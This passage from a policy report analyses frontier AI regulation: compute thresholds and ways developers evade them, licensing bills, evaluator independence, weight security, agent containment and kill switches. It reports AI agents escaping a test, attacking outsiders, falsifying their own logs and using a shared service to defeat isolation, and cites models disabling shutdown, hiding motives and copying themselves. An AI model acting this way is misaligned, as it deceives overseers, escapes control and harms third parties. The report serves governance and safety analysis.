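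A developer can also split a run across sites. With 1,000 chips, each of ten sites would do $10^{24}$ operations in 30 days. Under the AI Act, the total counts, so a split run isn't exempt, but somebody has to add up the parts. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code. The run in the example takes 7.2 million chip-hours. A warning at one-twentieth of that would catch a customer who divided the run equally among ten cloud companies, but not one who used 50, unless the companies shared their counts.

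Probably no one can yet train a frontier model that way. Start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but only with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far below frontier size. In one such run, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so an internet provider looking for constant heavy traffic might have missed it.

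Governments currently accept most developers' reports of total compute without verifying them. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on these reports, and that Britain relies on voluntary testing.

### Whether to measure compute or capability

Hernandez thinks compute is an imprecise proxy that companies will game, and wants the law to name dangerous capabilities rather than compute. The plan that Barnett analyses would instead prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, and send new chips only to those centres.

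Developers can get around a compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and distils it into a smaller model below the threshold, which it sells. A developer can also improve an existing model with further training that usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. How well these methods work depends on the rule. The large unreleased model may fall outside the AI Act, which mainly covers models that companies put on the market, but training it would already violate Barnett's rule.

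Compute also tracks danger poorly over time. Frontier training runs have doubled in size about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are nowhere near the frontier. This is a reason to raise the threshold, and some researchers want the EU to move to $10^{26}$. But better methods also let developers get dangerous abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower it, so no single threshold can address both problems.

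Barnett's main argument for regulating compute is that a rule about chips can prevent a dangerous model from being built. A capability test can only be run on a model that already exists, and once a dangerous model exists, its government can't prove to others that it has deleted every copy.

The tests are also unreliable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to make results tell us much outside the specific settings of the test. In 2025, AISI criticised tests of whether models scheme against their users for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

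That criticism applies to tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of what it can do are more reliable, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too few attempts or the wrong tools, or that the model held back. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. This is a difficulty for Hernandez, because a developer that wants to stay under a capability threshold has to show that its model can't do something.

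The two measures work better together, because officials can use compute to decide which few companies to inspect and tests to find out what those companies have built. Developers can also test the copies they save during training and could stop before the model is finished, which partly answers Barnett's point about timing. The AI Act already combines the two measures in a limited way by letting a company above the threshold contest the presumption of risk with evidence about the model. Neither measure detects a developer who secretly trains a dangerous model on a small cluster.

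### What companies must report

The EU and California already require some reporting. Since August 2025, a company whose model crosses the EU threshold has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The largest of these developers must also publish their safety frameworks.

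Under California's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' falsification of their records during the Hugging Face attack might have met the deception test, while the Medicare breach probably would have met neither test. There is still no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

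A capability report can describe its tests accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey on how people used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. A regulator that filed such reports without reviewing them would have missed these weaknesses.

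Whistleblowers could tell officials about runs and incidents that a company leaves out. California bars large developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. That gap may matter, because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who are unsure whether they are protected will probably say less.

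### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms look better than those of METR's earlier 11-week review.

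Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors work for the government and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators says that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company.

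As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. The companies had a real concern that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival, but the details a company most wants to protect can also show whether a model is dangerous.

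Evaluators with inside access find things that a test from outside would miss. METR (2026) reported on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI probably would not have let an outsider try this over the internet.

None of this was compulsory in early December 2026. The White House had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, but under a voluntary accord. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

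### Privacy and civil liberties

Monitoring gives governments information they could abuse. Ansari lists the risks as leaks of commercial secrets, invasions of personal privacy, and misuse of a chip registry by an oppressive government. He thinks better engineering alone cannot remove the conflict between confidentiality and verification, because inspectors can verify less when they are allowed to see less.

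The seriousness of the objection depends on what officials collect. Chip-hours and power readings from clusters of 800 chips would mostly come from large companies and a few research centres. Disclosing them would threaten commercial secrecy much more than personal privacy. Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to large clusters, analysing sensitive data confidentially, and requiring several parties to approve any use of the same equipment for enforcement. Secure areas inside chips might eventually let a developer prove how much compute it used without showing anyone the model, but Ansari reports that the secure areas on current AI chips can't yet cover many chips working together.

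Monitoring what people do with models is far more intrusive, because their requests include medical questions, legal problems and political plans. Barnett's plan lets people keep running today's models, but he thinks that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. They could look for forbidden uses, or verify only that the chips were running approved models. The second option would intrude much less on privacy, because it wouldn't involve inspecting people's requests.

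Governing training runs of $10^{25}$ does not require total control of computing infrastructure today, because 100 chips would take eight years to reach that threshold. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, argues that it does, because AI compute is just distributed computing. He would be closer to right about a threshold of $10^{23}$, which a single server can reach in a year, because officials would then have to watch university departments and hospitals. A legislature could prevent this by writing a minimum cluster size into the law. But if dangerous models could be trained with that little compute, it would have to choose between leaving some of them unwatched and monitoring a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

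## Licensing: requiring permission before training or release

Officials who monitor a company may learn that it is about to train or release a dangerous model but have no power to stop it. Licensing gives them that power by making training or release unlawful until an authority approves it. How much control a state gains depends on practical choices, which are easiest to see by following an imaginary model through the process.

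### One model's path to a licence

Suppose an American developer wants to train a model, Heron, with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A licensing law needs a trigger, a test for whether a project requires permission. Heron would exceed the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations that makes a company a "frontier developer" under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace*.

A badly chosen trigger can miss new models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers a system if training cost more than $100 million at cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On chips that do $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, training Heron would take about 208 million chip-hours, or over $400 million at $2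 an hour. Heron would therefore meet the cost test, but a new model has no earnings from the previous year, so it might fall outside the law when officials know least about it.

The government also has to choose whether to require permission before training, before the developer uses the model internally, or before release. A release licence would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A licence for internal use might not have covered it either, because the agents broke out during a test, and testing has to come before any decision about use. A training licence could have covered the model and included conditions on how OpenAI isolated it during testing.

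Another option is to license the company, as banking law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. When it grants a charter, Congress can't assess models that don't exist yet, so Jayapal would also require federal approval before companies release high-risk systems.

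Heron's developer would next file an application covering the planned compute, the security of the weights and the tests it will run. Jayapal would also make executives sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowing lie, but a prosecutor with the company's emails and test records could prove such a lie much more easily than an intention to cause a catastrophe.

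The authority then needs a safety standard, and the burden of proof may matter more than how the standard is worded. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

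Suppose Heron breaks into a simulated company network in three attempts out of ten. Under Anthropic's draft, Heron would probably go on sale, because officials could not show that a disaster of that size was imminent. If the developer had to prove that Heron was safe, it would probably not be released, because a model that fails to break into a network in a test may still be able to do it.

### What the evaluator can tell the authority

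Someone has to run the tests, and the result depends on how good they are. Let $d$ be the share of models that are dangerous, $s$ the chance that the tests catch a dangerous one, and $f$ the chance that they wrongly fail a safe one. The probability that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

$$\frac{d(1-s)}{d(1-s) + (1-d)(1-f)}$$

With invented values of 5% for $d$, 80% for $s$ and 10% for $f$, a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before testing. But about 70% of the models that fail would have been safe, so the authority would refuse many harmless products. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the risk after a pass would be 2.8%.

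Nobody knows the true values, which is one reason to doubt that regulators have the expertise for the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, points out that the evaluation methods, the metrics for loss of control and the certified assessors do not yet exist and will take years to develop. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has some of the expertise, since it could already measure Kimi K3's hacking ability. But Congress can grant a regulator the power to refuse permission long before anyone knows how to use that power well, and a regulator that can't tell safe models from dangerous ones will end up approving or refusing nearly all of them.

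The evaluator's independence also matters. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but the companies they test could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator could still be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage bonds paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that soon collapsed.

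### Conditions, revocation and penalties

Suppose the authority approves Heron on condition that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, logs what its agents do and reports any break-in within 72 hours. If the logging stops, the authority can suspend the licence and order the developer to switch the model off, without having to show that anyone has been hurt.

This works only because the developer controls every copy. A regulator can't in practice revoke its approval of an open-weight model after release, so it has to judge beforehand everything that people might do with the model, including after they remove its safeguards. That is a good reason to set a stricter standard for open-weight models. But American developers would face a limit that Moonshot does not, and Americans could still download Moonshot's models.

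To deter violations, fines have to exceed what a company gains by ignoring the rule. Lieu's bill would charge up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day, so it could pay even the higher fine and keep some revenue, though not necessarily a profit. It could less easily accept prison sentences for its executives.

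### Which defects of outcome rules it removes

Licensing helps most with irreparable harm, because the authority can refuse a licence before the harm occurs. It also helps when a company could not pay for the damage. The $1 billion firm that had no financial reason to spend $10 million on precautions would have to spend it to get a licence, whatever its assets. Licensing also makes tracing easier, at least for applicants, because they give their names and describe their systems in advance.

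The people most likely to misuse a model may never apply for a licence. Officials would have to find them through chip records, power readings or informants, and punish them after the violation, much as they do under an outcome rule. But training without a licence is easier to prove than an attempt to cause a disaster, and the police could act before anyone was hurt.

A licensing authority can also make mistakes. It can approve a model that causes a disaster, whereas a court's mistake would be to wrongly acquit someone afterward. It can also deny the public a useful model, and nobody may ever find out that the refusal was wrong.

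### The bills in Congress

Four proposals show how far American legislators were willing to go in early December 2026.

| Bill | Permission needed | Who examines the models | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | Announced for introduction in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
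| FRONTIER Act, as revised | None in general; the government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations | Original introduced July 23; revised without its Republican co-author's formal support |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Before work on "advanced" AI | A new federal department | H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), comes closest to an ordinary product licence. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that voluntary promises fail because a company that puts safety first can fall behind its competitors. A licence addresses this problem within one country because every developer there must wait for the same approval. But Schiff's bill applies at release, so it would do little about models that companies use only internally.

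The SAFE AI Act goes further in that respect, since government evaluators would also test models before internal deployment. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the later draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could cover an event like the Medicare breach without proof that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

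The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs seems enforceable because officials can count chips, but a limit on capability growth would be much harder to enforce. A developer can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, and tests such as METR's are least reliable for the most capable models.

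If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, its main duties would start in July 2028 because of the 18-month delay, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that limits on AI research by AI need to be in place within nine months. His deadline rests on an uncertain forecast that such research could be almost fully automated by the summer of 2027. Even if that happened a year later, the bill's main duties would start at about the same time as the automation they are meant to restrain.

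Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would mainly collect information. As introduced, it would require every frontier developer to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that a revised version of the bill adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The bill sets no binding federal safety standard, so officials who wanted to block models would have to justify each decision separately.

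The original FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. The revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, had not formally joined the revised version by December 4. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he hoped for a committee hearing on the original in November.

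The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, combines a prohibition with a permit system. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license work on advanced AI and have complete access to the companies' digital and physical infrastructure. Its secretary would define "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology changed. This would keep the rule current but give one official a great deal of power over who may do research. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten.

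Republicans as well as Democrats have proposed testing before sale, and not only in response to the break-ins. The Republican senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored a 2025 bill that would have kept advanced AI off the market until it met safety criteria under an Energy Department programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

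Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would be 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House. Wiblin suggests attaching money for CAISI to a spending bill that the president can't easily veto. That would help build the expertise a licensing system needs, though it would not create one.

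### What the White House already asks for

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to ArcaMax. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, likewise describes a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations as one of the administration's voluntary safeguards. Apart from any export controls, neither account describes federal approval as a legal condition of release. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues suggest that companies already need approval to release a model, writing that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

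Approval could still be necessary in practice. A company that depends on government contracts might wait for the reviewers' consent even though no law requires it. If that is happening, the United States has an informal licensing system with no published standard and no clear right to appeal. MONITOR could then protect companies as well as restrict them, because an agency acting under a statute generally has to give reasons that a court can review.

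The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

In early December, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues mention no penalty for missing the deadline. Missing it would break no law under the accord, although it might damage a developer's relationship with the government. Any findings would come later, because the deadline is only for hiring an auditor. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but a licensing authority also has to decide whether those controls are good enough,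 and it can refuse permission if they aren't.

### What the states and the European Union can do

American states have moved faster than Congress, but mostly without requiring permission. California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits in 2028. All three let developers release a model without the state's prior approval.

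The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends relying on companies' published frameworks as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Officials can enforce a published framework, and the company can update it as quickly as its methods change. But because the company writes the framework, it can make compliance easy by promising little. An Illinois auditor who finds perfect compliance with a weak framework learns very little about whether the model is safe.

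State definitions also leave gaps. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths or damage. One attack that did $2 billion of damage would count, but a thousand separate break-ins that did $2 million each might not.

California may soon go much further. The outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency, and that independent evaluators oversee every major AI company. He also wants the legal authority to cap the compute a company may use for AI research done by AI. These were still recommendations to a legislature due back on December 7, though the incoming governor has pledged to follow through. Wiblin adds that the state's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.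 The case will test how well existing law applies to harm that no employee intended.

Companies could respond to strict rules by leaving California. Wiblin replies that they can't move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that state law can reach a company that does business there, with some limits. He is probably right about the next year. Over five or ten years a company could open laboratories elsewhere, but it would still want to sell to Californians, which gives the state some leverage. The state has much less leverage over a foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in California.

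The European Union has stronger powers than any American state. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers are not a licensing system, because a developer can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, and the Commission has to discover the danger before it can act. Withdrawal can be quick and complete for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it does not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

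### What the developers ask for

The leading American developers say they want binding rules. Reuters reported on September 9 that OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation. In early December OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues quote it.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a congressional override of state laws could take effect quickly, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to build. In the meantime, developers could face neither state rules nor effective federal ones. OpenAI's support for regulation is therefore worth more if the state laws stay in force until the federal tests are ready.

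Anthropic's position changed considerably during the autumn. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the company's leaked draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to block a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company then promised changes.

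On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much stricter outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wants developers to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and he wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control.

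The waiting period would work differently from a delay before release. If a regulator takes 90 days to review each model, and the developer carries on with the next one in the meantime, every product reaches customers 90 days late but progress inside the company need not slow down. A wait before a model can do AI research interrupts development itself. If a generation takes $b$ days to build and the law adds $w$ days, a developer gets through

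$$\frac{365}{b + w}$$

generations a year. The table compares having no wait with the 14 days that Anthropic has imposed on itself and the upper end of Amodei's proposal.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.9 a year | 1.4 a year |
| 30 | 12 a year | 8.3 a year | 3.0 a year |
| 5 | 73 a year | 19 a year | 3.8 a year |

However fast AI systems become at research, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four model generations a year. It would slow progress relatively little while people still do much of the work, and most if development suddenly sped up, which is the effect Amodei wants. But this limit assumes that each generation needs the help of the one before. A developer could keep using an older model during the wait, or describe its new model as a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier. To prevent this, an inspector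 would have to monitor the company's internal work.

### Capture and delay

Smaller companies suspect that large competitors ask for regulation to protect themselves from competition. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks the firms able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but says nothing about how to make the officials who could shut it down behave well.

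How much a licence favours large firms depends on where the threshold is. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test, at $1 billion over three years, would spend 6% of its yearly AI budget on compliance. A rival with a yearly budget of $20 billion would spend 0.1%. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would pay nothing. The burden would therefore fall hardest on second-rank developers, the companies best placed to challenge the leaders. Free government testing and a fee that rises with compute would reduce the problem.

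The leaked draft suggests a different kind of capture. Anthropic was asking for a weaker power to block models and for evaluators the companies could pay, which would help any large developer whether or not small ones were kept out. So far, legislators worried about capture have more evidence that companies want a weak standard than a strict one.

Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer. A government that can refuse a licence can use that power against a company it dislikes, or to get favours from one it likes. Published criteria, written reasons and court appeals make such abuse more difficult, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. But a court that must decide quickly whether a model is dangerous will probably rely on the government experts whose judgement the company is disputing.

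Amodei writes that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A developer that delays could therefore fall behind quickly. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. A national rule would spare a careful company this disadvantage against its American rivals, because they would have to wait too.

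A strict licence in the United States alone would not protect the country, because foreign developers could catch up. If American developers started nine months ahead and lost three months to foreign ones with each generation, their lead would be gone after three generations. It would probably last longer, because foreign developers learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' outputs, so they would slow down somewhat too. But the more a government values its lead, the more a strict licence at home will depend on whether other governments also accept one.

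## Containment: securing model weights and stopping running systems

A licence can require a developer to keep a model on its own servers, but that condition achieves little if a spy copies the weights or an agent gets onto the internet. Containment involves three tasks: preventing the theft or release of the weights, keeping the running model within its permitted environment, and shutting it down if it gets out. A company can fail at one and still succeed at another. OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026, but the model behind them still ran on the company's servers, so OpenAI could switch it off, though doing so would not have stopped a stolen copy running elsewhere.

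### Keeping the weights from thieves

The best-known scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably keep out. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

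| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

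The budgets are based on human hackers at 2024 prices. At AISI's estimate of $46 a run, $1,000 would now buy about 20 attempts by GLM-5.2 at a network attack that takes a human expert 20 hours. It completed only a third of the attack on average, but the lower security levels probably offer less protection than in 2024.

There is little evidence on which level developers reach, and most of it comes from the companies. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted it. That is level 3 at most, and it was the company's own target rather than an outsider's measurement. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 indirectly suggests that it could not keep out a determined state, although those agents started inside the company and its weights may have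 had stronger protection.

Developers can make model weights harder to steal by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. If a company capped outgoing traffic from a cluster at 10 GB a day, enough for more than a billion words of answers, copying 1 TB of weights would take 100 days, compared with about two hours at one gigabit per second. Compression would shorten this, but the company would still have much longer to notice a theft over the network. The cap would not stop an employee with a portable drive.

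Even if a developer secured its model weights perfectly, a rival could still learn how it trained the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to this know-how and lists 44 ways it could leak. A researcher could pass on some of it in a brief conversation, and controlling what researchers say to friends would restrict their lives far more than securing a file does.

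### Access through the developer's servers

A developer that sells access through its own servers can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide. A government can therefore stop the use of a hosted model quickly, but it may also cut off people it did not mean to target.

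Under staged access, a company first gives a capability to a small group, then expands the group as it learns how people use it. OpenAI has done this with GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. Staged access gives defenders a head start, but the company has to judge who counts as a defender. An approved user may also be dishonest or careless with a password.

The head start ends when an open-weight model catches up. In the Vals test of simulated break-ins, DeepSeek's downloadable model already scored close to OpenAI's restricted one.

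### Keeping a running system inside its limits

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its payroll program. Isolation means the agent works on a machine with no connection to the internet or to the company's other computers. Limited permissions mean it gets a copy of the program but no bank passwords. An action log records every command it runs, so staff can spot trouble and later work out what happened.

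All three make the agent less useful or more expensive to run. An agent without internet access cannot look up documentation, but a company must secure every connection it adds for convenience. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated through a shared internal service. Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified their logs, so a company should store logs where the agents cannot write to them.

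Even very good defences sometimes fail when a company runs agents billions of times. If isolation failed in one run in 10,000 and monitoring missed one escape in 100, there would be one unnoticed escape per million runs, or 2,000 in two billion runs. This calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently, but an agent that took over a service shared by the isolation system and the monitor could defeat both at once.

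The changes OpenAI and Anthropic made after the summer of 2026 mostly added scrutiny and delay. They include outside tests of OpenAI's monitoring, METR's access inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help build the next one. These changes make it more likely that somebody will notice a problem, but they do not in themselves make it harder for an agent to leave its environment.

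OpenAI's tests of the normal ChatGPT setup suggest that leaving the ordinary safeguards on would be an easier improvement. But testers sometimes have to turn them off, and those tests are the most dangerous, so they most need strong isolation.

### Kill switches

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models, stop them from answering requests, and cut off particular users. Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

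Some incidents covered by the bill involve harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Others could happen before anyone is hurt, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor, though officials would have to detect the sabotage or concealment before they could respond.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the attack began in a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. But the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. The text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters could hardly have considered it.

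Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the bill the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. Federal officials could inspect the site afterwards to check that the company had obeyed. The German broadcaster DW objects that this relies on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The objection matters most when a company thinks the government is wrong, since a company that knows its agents are attacking strangers will usually want to stop them too.

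In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that only the companies would decide to use. On September 16, Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill largely avoids covering such software, because it applies only to expensive models with large revenues, and it lets regulators require a fallback to an earlier version. Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. The two bills do differ on who would use it. As of December 4, Congress had reached no consensus on kill switches,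 according to CityNews.

A kill switch works only if someone still controls the machines, because that person has to end the program or cut off its power. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* warns that a model might disable the switch, hide its motives or copy itself elsewhere, and says models have already tried all three. An order to the developer would not stop a copy on someone else's computer.

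In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes AI chips that stop after a licensed amount of computing unless an authority renews the licence. The authority could shut down a model by refusing renewal, without finding the machine or persuading its owner. If each licence lasted a week, every copy on such chips would stop within a week.

This would help only with chips that had the feature, and older chips would keep working for years. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, but Ansari estimates that a secure meter could take up to four years to develop, which suggests that a version able to resist a determined owner is much further off. Short licences would also make an outage at the licensing authority dangerous for any hospital that relied on AI, and the authority would have enormous power over everyone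 who used the chips.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

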